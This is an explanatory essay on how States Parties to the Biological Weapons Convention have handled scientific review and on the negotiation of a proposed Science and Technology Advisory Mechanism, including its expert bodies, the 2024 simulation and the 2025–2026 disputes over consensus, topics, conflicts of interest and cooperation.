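# Scientific advice for the Biological Weapons Convention, compared with the international AI science panels

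## Why the Biological Weapons Convention has no standing science body

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans states from developing, producing and stockpiling biological and toxin weapons. It has been in force since 1975 and was the first treaty to outlaw a whole class of weapons of mass destruction worldwide. More than 180 countries have joined as States Parties. They have never set up a permanent body to advise them on how advances in biology affect the ban, but since 2023 they have been negotiating one, the Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism (the science mechanism). In the same period, two international bodies have begun publishing assessments of artificial intelligence for governments: the International AI Safety Report and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

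The Convention has no inspectors to check whether members comply, and no organisation that could employ them. Its secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit, works inside the United Nations in Geneva. The unit had three staff in 2021, and the States Parties have since added one post, which runs only to 2027.

In the 1990s, states began negotiating a protocol, a supplementary treaty that would have added verification, but the talks ended after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. According to the Arms Control Association, a US non-governmental group, Washington objected that the protocol would not strengthen compliance and could harm American security and commercial interests. The draft had included text on scientific advice, which Russia drew on fifteen years later for its own proposal. Littlewood and Lentzos (2024), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, describe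 China, Iran and Russia as the main advocates of a return to a binding treaty of that kind. The dispute over verification still matters for a science body, because a government that wants verification first has a reason not to agree to anything smaller.

### How States Parties have reviewed science

Article I of the Convention defines a biological weapon by its intended purpose rather than by a list of banned germs, so the ban can apply to techniques that nobody foresaw. Revill, Anand and Persi Paoli (2021) point out in *Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the Biological Weapons Convention*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), that new science still matters because it can change how useful such weapons look, undermine export controls, or improve the detection of outbreaks. Biotechnology research has also spread, with researchers publishing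 in 31 countries in 1990 and 113 by 2018.

States Parties review the treaty at Review Conferences, normally held every five years. A single sentence in Article XII requires these reviews to take account of relevant new developments in science and technology, but the treaty does not say who should find or assess them. Many States Parties came to think that a brief look every five years was too slow. CBW Events' *Opening of WG6 and setting the scene for discussion of S&T developments* (2025), one of Richard Guthrie's daily reports from the Convention's meetings, adds that once a development has been identified, someone must still work out its implications. Guthrie gives the example of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, saying that opinions about its implications have already shifted in the short time since it left the experimental stage.

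In 2011 the Seventh Review Conference agreed to look at science every year, from a list of topics that it fixed for the whole five-year cycle. In Russia's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (2016), a working paper for the next conference, the time this left for science comes to about four and a half hours a year. Scientists had complaints too. National science academies held a roundtable in April 2016, and IAP's *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention*, the summary by their global network, lists what participants disliked:

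- the rigid list of topics
- too much input from non-specialists
- invited experts who described their field without getting to what it meant for the treaty
- questions from States Parties that nobody answered

Participants also felt that the science was being overlooked amid the general business of the meetings. One suggestion was to hold a separate meeting with its own report.

The 2016 Review Conference failed to agree on a work programme, but a year later States Parties agreed on one for 2018–2020, with five short expert meetings a year. The science meeting, MX2, had two days to cover recent developments, risk assessment, a code of conduct for scientists and, in 2018, genome editing.

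The BWC Meeting of Experts' *Report of the 2019 Meeting of Experts* (2019) records that ninety-six delegations attended and three outside specialists spoke as guests. Under each scientific heading, the agreed report lists who spoke and then notes that "various views were expressed". The substance of the discussion is in an annex that the chair wrote on his own responsibility, and which the meeting noted "had not been agreed and had no status". One delegation asked the meeting to recommend a Scientific and Advisory Committee, in words very close to Russia's draft of 2016. Some others objected to the procedure or the wording, and the proposal went into the chair's annex. The pandemic then delayed the 2020 round, and in 2022 the States Parties formally regretted that they had reached no consensus on the outcomes of any of the expert meetings.

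The separate meeting resolved one complaint but not the main problem, which was that MX2 could reach conclusions only by consensus. Under this rule, a decision passes only if no participating state objects, so any finding that one government disliked stayed out of the agreed text. The meeting lasted only two days, but a longer one would not have helped much. The International Science Council (2025), a worldwide federation of scientific bodies, says the Convention's scientific input to date has come from ad hoc expert panels and occasional submissions by national delegations.

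### Three designs for a science body

Proposals for better scientific advice are nearly as old as the treaty. In 1980 Argentina asked for a "periodic evaluation" of science, in 1986 the Soviet Union, Hungary and East Germany asked for a group of scientific experts, and in 2001 the European Union asked for an advisory panel. By 2021 there seemed to be little outright opposition. Of the 42 governments that answered a survey by Revill and colleagues, 39 rated a review mechanism "important" or "essential". About 140 States Parties did not answer, and the researchers warn against treating the figures as representative. Still, most of the argument since 2016 has been about who should sit on such a body.

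In a 2016 paper, Russia proposed a small Scientific Advisory Committee of about 20 members. The Convention's three regional groups (the non-aligned and other states, the Western Group and the Eastern European Group) would appoint the members for five years. Members would serve as independent experts, meet once a year with states sharing the cost, and record minority views when they could not agree on conclusions. Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden proposed a similar forum in 2019, with 21 members and a roster of other specialists it could consult.

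The best argument for a small committee is continuity. Its members stay long enough to learn the treaty and the needs of its diplomats, which should make their advice more usable. But 20 or 25 people cannot know all the relevant fields. Members also have to be chosen, and under Russia's terms each of the three regional groups would have made its appointments by consensus. The committee could have started work only after all three had done so, which means a single government that objected could have kept it from ever meeting.

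The United States wanted a body open to all. In its own 2016 paper, which Revill and colleagues quote, every State Party could nominate technical experts, though probably only one or two each "so the body is not unwieldy". They would meet in person once a year, could work by email and teleconference in between, and would write in plain language on subjects that States Parties chose annually. The United Kingdom argued on similar lines, as did Finland, Norway and Sweden in a joint paper. (Sweden thus backed an open process in 2016 and a closed committee three years later.)

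One government told the survey that openness is a matter of principle, because all States Parties have the right to take part in any discussion under the Convention. There is also a practical argument, which is that a larger group covers more fields and passes knowledge to countries with fewer specialists. But an open meeting also lets governments decide what kind of expert attends. A veteran of another advisory body told the UNIDIR team that large open meetings can look political because countries "will send who they want". MX2 was open to every State Party, so its record is evidence against this design, at least where the open meeting has to agree its own conclusions.

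In the survey, 23 governments preferred limited membership and 12 preferred some form of open participation. Both the Western and the non-aligned respondents were divided, so the split did not follow the usual groupings.

Revill and colleagues then sketched a hybrid model, which joins the two. It would run in steps:

1. Experts whom States Parties nominate, along with some from outside government, hold an open technical meeting for a week.
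2. A rapporteur from the Implementation Support Unit turns the proceedings into a factual report.
3. A committee of 20 works out what the report implies, drafts short briefings and, where appropriate, recommendations. The chair of the Meeting of States Parties, the shorter annual meeting between Review Conferences, picks its members from national nominations.
4. The committee's leaders present the results to that annual meeting.

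The hybrid appeals mostly for political reasons, because it gives a seat to any government that insists on one while keeping the drafting group small enough to write a readable text. CBW Events reported that by August 2025 most delegates who stated a preference were happy with a hybrid, even where it included elements they were less keen on. The design now under negotiation is a hybrid. Having two bodies makes it harder to organise, and the old dispute about membership moves to the small committee, where states can argue over who picks the members and how far those members may go beyond what the open meeting heard.

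The designs differ only modestly in cost. The UNIDIR team estimated the annual cost, without language interpretation, at about $405,000 for the small committee, $400,000 for the hybrid and $319,000 for the open body. Most of the gap between the small committee and the open body arises because the committee would meet twice a year and the open body once. With one meeting a year, the small committee would cost about $330,000. The largest item in all three estimates is $188,580 for one extra full-time post in the Implementation Support Unit. Many States Parties would have paid less than $100 a year.

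### The chemical weapons model

The most often cited example is the Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the equivalent treaty for chemical weapons. The board has operated since 1997, first with 20 members and later with 25. Members serve in a personal capacity, not as government representatives, and their terms rotate. Speakers at a meeting that UNIDIR (2026) helped to convene credited this with keeping the board independent and legitimate.

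The OPCW's Director-General appoints the board's 25 members from candidates nominated by states. Members serve three-year terms, renewable once, and elect their own chair every year. The Director-General typically sends the board specific questions and passes its advice on to the member states. When the members lack the necessary knowledge, temporary working groups bring in outside specialists to study one subject, often one the board itself has suggested.

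Revill and colleagues cite a 2009 doctoral thesis by Katie Smallwood, who found that some of the board's members kept very close ties to their national delegations. Rotating members can also leave the board short of expertise. In 2009 the Director-General made an exception and extended the terms of five members out of concern about a severe gap.

The bigger difficulty is replacing the institutional support that the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board relies on. The Chemical Weapons Convention itself provides for the board, the OPCW hosts its normal sessions and pays for them from the regular budget, and a permanent secretariat supports its work. Most importantly, a Director-General chooses the members, frames the questions and receives the answers. The Biological Weapons Convention has no equivalent official, so its States Parties would have to do each of those jobs collectively or agree on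 someone to do them. They would have to negotiate steps that the OPCW handles as routine administration. Some delegations made a version of this point at the 2019 expert meeting, where they cautioned against too simple a comparison between the two regimes.

### What the Ninth Review Conference decided

The Ninth Review Conference met in Geneva in late 2022, the year in which Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of biological weapons activity. Delegates considered science review in some detail, but in the final week they cut more and more of that detail as they looked for wording that nobody would block. In *The closing of the Review Conference and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2023), Guthrie calls the outcome "consensus by deletion" combined with "consensus by deferral". The conference also failed to agree on its usual article-by-article review of the treaty, in which Article XII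 requires attention to new science.

Only one short paragraph on science survived in the *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022). In it, the States Parties decided "to develop with a view to establishing a mechanism" to review and assess relevant science and technology and advise them. This committed them to work on a mechanism but did not create one. A new Working Group was to make "appropriate recommendations" so that they could establish it.

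The paragraph just before the science paragraph uses the same wording for a second mechanism, on international cooperation under Article X, which covers the peaceful uses of biology. The UNIDIR survey helps explain why the two were paired. Sixteen of 17 non-aligned respondents thought a science body should deal with international cooperation, compared with 7 of 16 Western ones. Among the few governments that saw little need for a science body, one reason was that Article X still had no institution of its own. Revill and colleagues had predicted that a science body would pass only as part of a wider package. The cooperation mechanism is to be "open to all States Parties", but the science paragraph contains nothing about who may take part. Negotiators had put off that question, which had divided them since 2016.

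The Working Group, which is open to all States Parties, has a much wider mandate than either mechanism. Its job is to recommend measures, possibly legally binding ones, to strengthen the Convention "in all its aspects". Besides cooperation and science, the mandate covers confidence-building and transparency, compliance and verification, national implementation, assistance and preparedness in case of an attack, and organisation and finance. The conference gave the group 15 days of meetings a year from 2023 to 2026 and urged it to finish before the end of 2025. Littlewood and Lentzos report that the group's first timetable set aside eight of those 60 days for science and technology in general and two for the science mechanism itself.

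The Working Group makes decisions by consensus, including the decision to adopt its final report. The report then goes to the Tenth Review Conference, due no later than 2027, or to an earlier Special Conference if States Parties request one. Review Conferences also proceed by consensus, so a single government can block the science mechanism in the Working Group or at the Review Conference. It can do so because of a dispute over verification or cooperation, even if it has no objection to scientific advice.

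## How the proposed science mechanism would work

Annex III of the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) contains a detailed design for the science mechanism. The group's chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, submitted the draft on 1 October 2025. The design is written as a decision for a Review Conference or Special Conference to adopt, with terms of reference and regulations attached. Delegates rewrote parts of it during 2026 but kept its basic structure of two standing bodies and occasional temporary groups.

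### What the mechanism could do

The mechanism would only advise. The October 2025 draft rules out any "decision-making authority or rights on matters of policy". The experts would monitor science and technology relevant to the Convention, assess the implications and report to States Parties. The draft lists several areas for their advice:

- developments that carry a significant risk of use for purposes contrary to the Convention
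- developments that could strengthen the Convention or help states to implement it
- national and international governance of science
- education and voluntary codes of conduct for scientists
- sharing news of advances so that countries can build up their own capacities

The last item covers anything else relevant. The list gives benefits as much space as risks, which many non-aligned governments had wanted. The cooperation mechanism in the same draft would have its own steering group, which would work with the science mechanism to find discoveries that countries could pursue together.

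The list does not include judging whether a state complies with the treaty. The draft would assign the science of verification to a separate working group on compliance, although the catch-all item might allow the science mechanism to do some of that work.

States would also choose the subjects. A Review Conference or Special Conference would set broad themes by consensus, and the annual Meeting of States Parties could then assign specific topics within them. Both the experts and individual governments could propose topics.

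### The expert groups

| | Review Group | Reporting Committee | Temporary working group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | One expert per State Party | Up to 25 | Up to 15 |
| Who chooses them | Each government | The Review Conference, from national nominees | The group's chair proposes names and any state can object |
| Meetings | Four days a year | Two three-day meetings a year | As needed |
| Product | Broad annual review of the assigned topics | Annual report with findings and recommendations | Report on one narrow question |

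Together the two standing bodies would have ten meeting days a year, compared with two for the earlier science meeting, MX2.

If every State Party named an expert, the Review Group would have more than 180 members. Each member should have expertise in a relevant field. All governments would receive a short résumé of every nominee, but the draft gives nobody the power to reject another government's nominee. A country with no expert in the group could send an observer and submit written views.

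Revill and colleagues proposed that a rapporteur write up the open meeting. The October 2025 draft instead requires the Review Group to adopt its review by consensus, the rule that hampered MX2. The draft partly addresses this problem because the review is to include "different and any minority views", so an expert who disagreed with a finding could record an objection rather than block it. At an August 2026 meeting that UNIDIR helped to convene, speakers from other advisory bodies said that recording dissent openly is often the more useful outcome. An expert could still refuse to adopt the review as a whole, and the draft has no provision for a vote if that happens.

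The Reporting Committee would consider the same topics as the Review Group and add recommendations to the Group's text. It too would work by consensus and record minority views. Its members could come from universities, research institutes, the biological industry, and defence and military organisations. The Review Conference would select them through consultations, aiming for a spread of scientific fields, regions and genders, and would prefer people who know how the Convention works. Members of both standing bodies would serve as individual experts, not as representatives of their governments.

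Some provisions on the committee are inconsistent. One clause sets its size at "up to 25" and another at exactly 25. Its members are supposed to come from the Review Group, where each country has one seat, yet each country may nominate several candidates.

The proposal leaves the committee's term of office blank. The general rule for both standing bodies is a three-year term, renewable once. Some of the first members, chosen by lottery, would serve two years so that the whole membership does not change at once. But the Review Conference, which appoints the committee, meets every five years, so three-year terms would end when no conference was due to fill the seats. The conference's president could replace a member who dropped out, but only for the rest of that member's term.

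The mechanism would bring in outside specialists mainly through temporary working groups. The Reporting Committee would recommend a group, and the mechanism's chairperson would propose it to States Parties under a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless a state objects in writing before a deadline. The group would also need enough money to start. The list of members would then go through its own silence procedure, so a single government would have two chances to stop the work. Members would have to be citizens of States Parties, but the group's chair could invite other specialists from universities, industry or elsewhere to contribute.

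### Leadership, conflicts of interest and money

A chairperson and two vice-chairpersons, called the Bureau, would lead the whole mechanism. Under the October 2025 draft, the Meeting of States Parties would appoint them every year from among the Review Group's experts. By August 2026, the text had the Review Group choose them instead, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*. If the appointment were late, the old Bureau would stay on, so a deadlock would not leave the mechanism without leaders.

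The chairperson would have a lot of influence. The Bureau would preside over both standing bodies and chair every temporary group, and the chairperson would also draft the agendas and decide which outside observers may attend the closed meetings.

Experts should immediately disclose to the chairperson any interest that could affect their impartiality or the appearance of it. The chairperson would then inform the other members and could ask the expert to stay out of the matter. Any member or State Party could report a suspected conflict of interest to the Bureau, and if the Bureau could not settle it, the Review Conference or the Meeting of States Parties could step in. The Bureau could suspend or dismiss an expert who broke the code of conduct. The draft does not require the mechanism to publish the disclosures, and it has no separate procedure for a conflict involving the chairperson.

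Most of the money would come from assessed contributions, the shares that States Parties must pay, though temporary groups could also draw on voluntary donations. Assessed contributions would cover the regular meetings of both standing bodies and Reporting Committee members' costs of taking part. The draft does not provide for Review Group members' costs in the same way, so a government would probably have to pay for its own expert or find a donor. The October 2025 text allowed experts to join online, which would have saved travel costs, but in August 2026 delegates agreed that both bodies would meet in person in Geneva.

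The BWC Working Group draft contains no total budget. It includes three new secretariat posts, compared with one in Revill and colleagues' estimate for a hybrid, and adds interpretation in six languages. At their 2021 price per post, the three posts would cost about $566,000 a year, more than their total for the whole hybrid.

The science mechanism might not get all three posts, though. Annex III assigns them to it, but Annex I creates three posts, bringing the Implementation Support Unit to seven staff, for all the unit's new tasks, including the cooperation mechanism. Delegates saw provisional costs for both mechanisms in December 2024, but CBW Events reported that these left out additional staff. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records that delegates agreed on the staffing paragraph in February 2026 with the numbers still blank.

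Whatever it cost, the mechanism would not be permanent at first. Its mandate would come up for renewal at the next Review Conference.

### One question through the calendar

At the August 2026 session, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Meyer pointed to recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. Suppose that States Parties wanted to know what AI-designed viruses mean for the treaty. Under the October 2025 draft, the question would move as follows:

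1. In December, the Meeting of States Parties assigns the topic.
2. By about the middle of March, the Review Group meets for four days and adopts its review. Its regular meeting should fall within 90 days of the December meeting.
3. Later in the year, the Reporting Committee holds its two three-day meetings and writes its report.
4. The next December, the chairperson presents both texts to the Meeting of States Parties.

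The process would take about 12 months from assignment to report. A question raised in January, just after the annual meeting, could take 11 months to be assigned, so the report would come about 23 months after the question was raised. These figures are calculated from the draft, which sets no overall deadline, and assume that the Meeting of States Parties takes place every December.

They also assume that the topic fits a theme the last Review Conference chose. A theme such as "AI and the life sciences" would cover AI-designed viruses, but a narrower one might not. States could then have to wait years for the next Review Conference to take up the question, unless they called a special one. The timetable also depends on the powers of the Meeting of States Parties, which governments dispute.

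One faster route is through the regulations, which let any member of a standing body add an item to its agenda if the item falls within the mandate. If an expert did this in January, in time for the Review Group's meeting by March, governments might have a report that December, about 11 months later. But the terms of reference describe the Review Group as working on topics that states have assigned. A member who did not want the discussion could argue that an unassigned topic was out of order, and the group adopts its agenda by consensus.

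The Reporting Committee could also recommend a temporary working group at any time of year. In February 2026 delegates settled on 60 days' notice for convening one, though the group's members could agree to shorten this. The group's report would still go formally to the next Meeting of States Parties, but the Implementation Support Unit could post findings online. Either standing body could also hold extra meetings.

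The Review Group's first meeting would probably miss the 90-day target. The chairperson, whom the founding conference would only just have appointed, would first have to invite governments to nominate experts. Governments would then have 60 days to do so, and the list should be available 45 days before the group meets. Together, these periods come to 105 days if governments use all their time.

### The 2024 simulation

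The InterAcademy Partnership (IAP) has already worked with the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine to simulate the hybrid model in two stages. The topic was what AI could mean for biosecurity and for cooperation under the Convention.

Two online sessions on 14 November 2023 stood in for the open body. They had the same agenda, and the organisers timed them so that people in different parts of the world could join. Each session lasted three hours, was held in English and was open only to people invited by the InterAcademy Partnership. More than 75 experts from 40 countries took part, according to the Partnership's *Towards a Scientific Advisory Body for the Biological Weapons Convention*.

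The small body met in Trieste, Italy, from 26 to 28 February 2024. The InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2024) lists 38 invited participants from 32 countries and 20 online observers. Some participants played the roles of chair, vice-chairs, rapporteurs, science adviser and Implementation Support Unit. After three briefings, the participants split into two groups to discuss how AI could help or harm cooperation and security. The science adviser drafted a report overnight, and the others then revised it. The organisers estimate in the InterAcademy Partnership's *Proof of Concept Meeting on a BWC Scientific Advisory Body Procedural Report* (2024) that an established board would probably need a month for that step.

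The process produced a text that diplomats could use. Participants singled out AI-assisted protein design as immediately relevant to the Convention and thought a temporary working group could usefully study it. They also suggested a primer on AI tools for States Parties. In one discussion they concluded that AI could narrow the gap between richer and poorer countries, and in another that it could widen it. The report includes both views and explains that the first discussion had not covered the resources needed to adopt and maintain the tools.

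In February 2024 the participants also noted that protein design tools did not scale to more complex systems such as viruses. That finding needed updating within two and a half years, by which time Meyer was citing reports of AI-designed viruses. The participants had expected some of AI's limits to ease, and they wanted the subject reviewed continuously, possibly as a standing agenda item.

The organisers concluded that the hybrid "is not a political compromise" and that each stage added something. They think the open body can identify and refine topics for the small one to examine in depth. The record supports this only in part. They had intended the November sessions to narrow the question for Trieste, but the Trieste agenda still covered benefits and risks for both security and cooperation. The discussion groups there also raised many of the same issues as the online sessions. It was only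 at the end that participants broadly agreed on sending selected issues to a temporary working group. That is better evidence for temporary groups than for two standing bodies, especially as the organisers did not test a small committee working alone.

Practical problems also arose. Some participants needed help with visas, and the topic called for expertise well beyond the life sciences. Letting diplomats and other scientists observe made the proceedings more transparent but raised the question of how to keep discussions confidential. The organisers' recommendations include name tags with each expert's own name, to make clear that the experts do not speak for a country.

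The conditions in Trieste were much easier than those a real mechanism would face. The organisers picked the experts themselves, putting scientific credentials ahead of nationality, whereas governments make the nominations in the October 2025 draft. The organisers also credited much of the success to their own networks as neutral hosts. Participants spoke under the Chatham House Rule, which allows people to repeat what they heard but not who said it. They endorsed the report informally, and it made no recommendations. Recommendations are a main task of the Reporting Committee and probably the part on which consensus would be hardest.

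Because the result bound no government, the exercise could not show whether a state would block a topic, object to an expert or press its nominee to reject an unwelcome finding. It also could not show whether States Parties would act on the advice. The organisers took their results to delegates in Geneva in December 2024, where representatives of Iran and Pakistan were among those who questioned the panel. The InterAcademy Partnership's *BWC* reports that Peter McGrath, who had chaired the Trieste meeting, told them the concept needed further refinement before and even during implementation.

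## What states disagree about and where the talks stand

In December 2024 the Working Group tried to finish part of its work early. Its chair, Meyer, proposed that a Special Conference in 2025 adopt the science and cooperation mechanisms while talks on verification and the other topics continued. The science mechanism looked close to ready. The open debate on it that month lasted just over an hour, and most speakers repeated points they had made before.

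Late on 12 December, the day before the session was due to end, Russia halted the closed-door consultations. According to CBW Events' *Assistance, response and preparedness under Article VII* (2024), its objection concerned the 2022 mandate, specifically whether paragraph 16 of the Review Conference's decisions applies to the paragraphs on the two mechanisms. Russia made its case in private, so its reasoning is known mainly from others' accounts. Meyer told delegates the next morning that they were now expected to finish every agenda item before either mechanism could start. He did not name Russia, and by custom nobody else did either. Belgium invited the objector to explain itself in the open meeting, but Meyer closed the session without hearing a reply. Russia said afterwards that it had raised its nameplate in time.

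Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, rejected Russia's reading. Thirty-nine states, including the United States, set out their own interpretation in a working paper, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). The Working Group's timetable also counts against Russia's reading. States Parties adopted it by consensus in 2023, and it reserved days for the mechanisms only in 2023 and 2024, which suggests that they expected to settle the mechanisms well before the rest.

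Iran also wanted everything settled together, but it had said so openly, telling delegates that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed". This position makes some sense, because a government that cares most about verification or cooperation loses bargaining power once other states have the parts they want. Guthrie counters that states gave up their simplest opportunity to test and refine the mechanisms before building anything larger.

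A majority of States Parties could still have called a Special Conference, and France prepared a declaration for them to sign. But by past practice, the conference would have needed consensus to adopt anything. The rules allow votes, but States Parties have never held one, and most are wary of starting because they could be in the minority next time.

### The drafts of 2025 and 2026

Meyer stayed on as chair and spent 2025 building a single text. He circulated a list of elements in May and a "rolling text" in July, while discussing the two mechanisms separately. His draft report of 1 October put the mechanisms back into one package with everything else, as Iran had wanted.

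The Working Group missed its target of finishing by the end of 2025. Delegates then moved some of the meeting days planned for August 2026 to February to keep up momentum. They also began marking the draft in colour, with green for text they had agreed formally and yellow for text agreed only in informal talks. According to CBW Events, the share of text marked green or yellow rose from roughly 60 per cent to 75 per cent during the February session. Even green text is provisional and binds no state unless the whole report passes.

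At the start of the August session, several delegations refused to confirm paragraphs they had accepted informally, and Meyer ended the first day early. He had already set aside two subjects on which views were far apart, the role of consensus and the powers of the Meeting of States Parties. On the second day he also set aside economic sanctions.

Much of the following account of the August arguments comes from speech-recognition transcripts on the United Nations website. These are not official records, so the speakers' arguments are paraphrased here.

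### Who receives the reports, and when

On 18 August delegates discovered they had accepted a sentence sending the Reporting Committee's annual reports to the Review Conference for consideration. South Korea, France and Panama said they had misunderstood what Meyer was asking them to approve.

Britain objected that the mechanism is supposed to advise on emerging science, and that holding five annual reports for one conference would seriously undermine the advice. Panama compared this with the cooperation mechanism, where nobody had proposed waiting five years to approve projects. The United States suggested sending the reports to the Meeting of States Parties every year, and Germany, France and South Korea supported the suggestion.

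Russia replied that Article XII gives the review of new science to the Review Conference, and that the article had not changed. It also complained that the American wording brought back the dispute over the annual meeting's powers. Iran wanted an extra step, in which the Reporting Committee would submit a consolidated report to the Review Group, which would consider it and send its own advice to the Review Conference. Germany warned that the timing might not work, because the committee could finish its report after the Review Group's last meeting before the conference.

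Russia's legal argument is not very strong. Article XII requires Review Conferences to take account of new science, but it does not stop other meetings from doing so. States Parties held annual science discussions after 2011 without amending the treaty.

A small group led by Pakistan found a compromise the next day. According to CBW Events, the Review Group will report to States Parties every year, and the Review Conference will receive a five-year compilation. Iran gets part of what it demanded because the mechanism's reports will go through the Review Group, and Britain and its supporters get annual advice.

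The compromise does not settle whether the annual Meeting of States Parties could act on a report. Russia and others want to keep decisions for the Review Conference, while other governments want the annual meeting to oversee the mechanisms and take over if a Review Conference cannot agree. The 2016 conference set a precedent for this when it left its work programme to the 2017 meeting. But the annual meeting held no substantive discussion in 2023, when Russia raised procedural objections, or in 2024, when it used about 25 minutes of its three days.

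### Consensus or recorded dissent

How the Review Group reaches its conclusions matters more when reports go through it. The October 2025 draft combined consensus with a record of minority views. In February some delegations pressed for consensus reports, although many of them could accept a text that set out all the experts' differing views. Others, including Meyer, said that a scientific judgement is not the same as a political one. Some also worried that detailed reporting rules would hinder the experts.

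Supporters of consensus see it as the basis of multilateral diplomacy, while critics say it gives every government a veto. The two sides are probably closer on reports than on decisions. A report that sets out a disagreement can satisfy a government that wants its expert's view on record, but a decision to create a temporary working group either passes or fails.

In February, delegates disagreed about whether each Review Conference should have to renew the mechanism or whether it should continue until a conference decided to end it. On 18 August, they accepted a paragraph under which the conference decides on renewal, leaving only the words "by consensus" unresolved. If those words stay, one government could end the mechanism by blocking its renewal.

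### Who chooses the topics

Delegations also disagreed about the words "by consensus" in the text on how the Review Conference would choose the mechanism's broad themes. In February, several wanted to delete them because the Working Group would otherwise be telling a Review Conference how to make its decisions. Others wanted to keep them.

The text that Meyer read out on 18 August let the Review Group discuss any specific topic that the Review Conference assigned or States Parties approved. Russia withheld its agreement that day. According to the UN transcript of 21 August, delegates accepted a revised paragraph that the Pakistani facilitator brought from the small group.

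The International Science Council has argued that experts should be able to raise topics themselves. A scientist may notice a development before any government knows to ask about it. Guthrie, who has served on advisory committees, adds that the way officials phrase a question can strongly influence the advice they get, and that experts may know of circumstances the officials do not. But governments that have spent years negotiating the limits of the mandate have a reason to keep control of the agenda. The October 2025 draft let experts propose topics but left the choice to states.

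The problem is most urgent for temporary working groups, because they are meant to study unexpected developments. Some delegations wanted to let only a Review Conference create one, which could mean a wait of up to five years. Others preferred to let the annual meeting do it, or to use the silence procedure in Meyer's draft. In August, delegates agreed on the paragraph about creating these groups after adding that each would exist for a specific time.

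### Regional and gender balance

Niger proposed that the choice of experts should reflect "equitable geographical representation". The draft had called only for "due reflection" of it. Niger considered this a promise to try and wanted an actual result. Many delegations supported the change. South Africa, Panama, Algeria and Thailand also wanted the text to mention gender balance, while Russia and Iran preferred that it mention equal opportunities for men and women.

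The United States asked for all of this language to be removed, as it had in February. When Meyer asked whether it could join a consensus, it was the only delegation to decline, and it gave no reason during the exchange. Meyer pointed out that UN members had spent many years negotiating these phrases. CBW Events reported no settlement by the end of the session.

The wording would not set quotas, so it would not guarantee a balanced committee, and a Review Conference could choose one without it. But smaller countries could cite it when arguing for balance. In December 2024, some delegates were already worried that countries with no suitable expert to nominate would not be heard.

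### Undeclared conflicts of interest

Under the paragraph that delegates discussed in August, members of the Reporting Committee and temporary working groups would be asked to submit a statement of any conflict of interest to the Implementation Support Unit. Meyer asked what would happen if an expert owned shares in a biological company and didn't disclose them, and whether States Parties would blame the expert or the government that had nominated the expert. Germany acknowledged that there would probably be no tangible consequences, and said that delegates had deleted language on this from earlier drafts.

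Russia wanted to drop the paragraph. It argued that each government is responsible for the expert it nominates, and that other states could use groundless accusations to block the experts' work. Cuba said the Convention had no means of checking the statements. India suggested making the statements voluntary, partly because it thought experience under the Chemical Weapons Convention had raised concerns about politicisation.

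Poland viewed that experience differently. It said that the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board has a similar rule, which also invites members to report each other's conflicts. Poland had never seen a state misuse that rule to attack a member's impartiality. Panama added that the board's rules require a member with a conflict to withdraw from the activity concerned or from all the work involved. Canada, Australia and the United States stressed that declaring an interest need not disqualify anyone. The most useful experts often have connections to industry or government, and readers of their advice should know about those connections.

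Several delegations offered amendments:

- France wanted experts to declare their interests before appointment, so that states could reconsider a nominee.
- Peru wanted the duty to continue throughout an expert's term.
- Britain suggested that the chair of the relevant body could review the membership of anyone who had submitted an incomplete or inaccurate statement.

Together, the French and British ideas would answer much of Meyer's question without punishing a government. An expert could still hide an interest, but Guthrie notes that scientists who are exposed can lose future appointments and funding, so experts tend to take these declarations seriously. Delegates left the matter unresolved.

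### Why a dispute over cooperation can block scientific advice

Under the Convention, states give up biological weapons and accept controls on dangerous uses of biology, and in return Article X promises them the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Western governments have mostly stressed security, while many developing countries see access to technology as a main reason to invest in the Convention. By August 2024, according to CBW Events, neither mechanism was likely to be adopted without the other. Two years later, delegates were rearranging paragraphs so that the decisions on the two mechanisms would mirror each other.

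Export controls are the hardest part of the cooperation dispute. Some importing countries say that sanctions and refused export licences violate Article X. Exporting countries insist on their right to refuse a sale that might contribute to a weapon. A small group led by India and Norway made some progress on 21 August, when delegates agreed a paragraph recalling what earlier Review Conferences had said about restrictions on transfers, and a line against hampering other countries' economic or technological development.

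The next line said national rules on transfers should be consistent with the Convention, "including inter alia Article X". The United States, France, Germany and Japan objected to singling out one article. Iran, Cuba, China and Belarus replied that the section was about Article X, so it made sense to name it. The United States then offered to accept the reference if delegates added a paragraph encouraging assistance to implement all the articles, including Article III, which forbids helping anyone acquire biological weapons. Iran answered with a paragraph urging states not to use Article III to restrict peaceful transfers. Meyer sent the issue back to the small group, and it remained open when the session ended.

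States divide differently over funding. The cooperation fund would depend on voluntary contributions, although India recalled that the original idea had been to use states' assessed contributions. In August the United States opposed accepting money from donors that are not States Parties, such as the European Union. Every other delegation that spoke favoured a wider pool of donors, and the Netherlands said it was unlikely to contribute if the EU could not. In February delegates had also argued over whether large donors should be allowed to observe the fund's steering group. Some feared that observer status would give donors too much influence, while others feared that donors would not contribute without it.

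These disputes can hold up the science text. On 18 August Russia repeatedly refused to confirm informally agreed paragraphs on the science mechanism, including one on a list of replacement experts, until other delegations confirmed a paragraph in Annex I, which deals with the Working Group's other topics. It did not say it objected to replacement experts. Russia and Iran have raised the most persistent objections, but by August the United States was alone in its positions on regional and gender balance and on outside donors, so the outcome no longer depended only on those two states.

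### The last session

By the end of August, delegates had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text, formally or informally, though this figure doesn't account for how difficult each part was to agree on. With five working days left, they still had to settle issues including the role of consensus, the powers of the annual meeting, export controls, donors and parts of the verification section.

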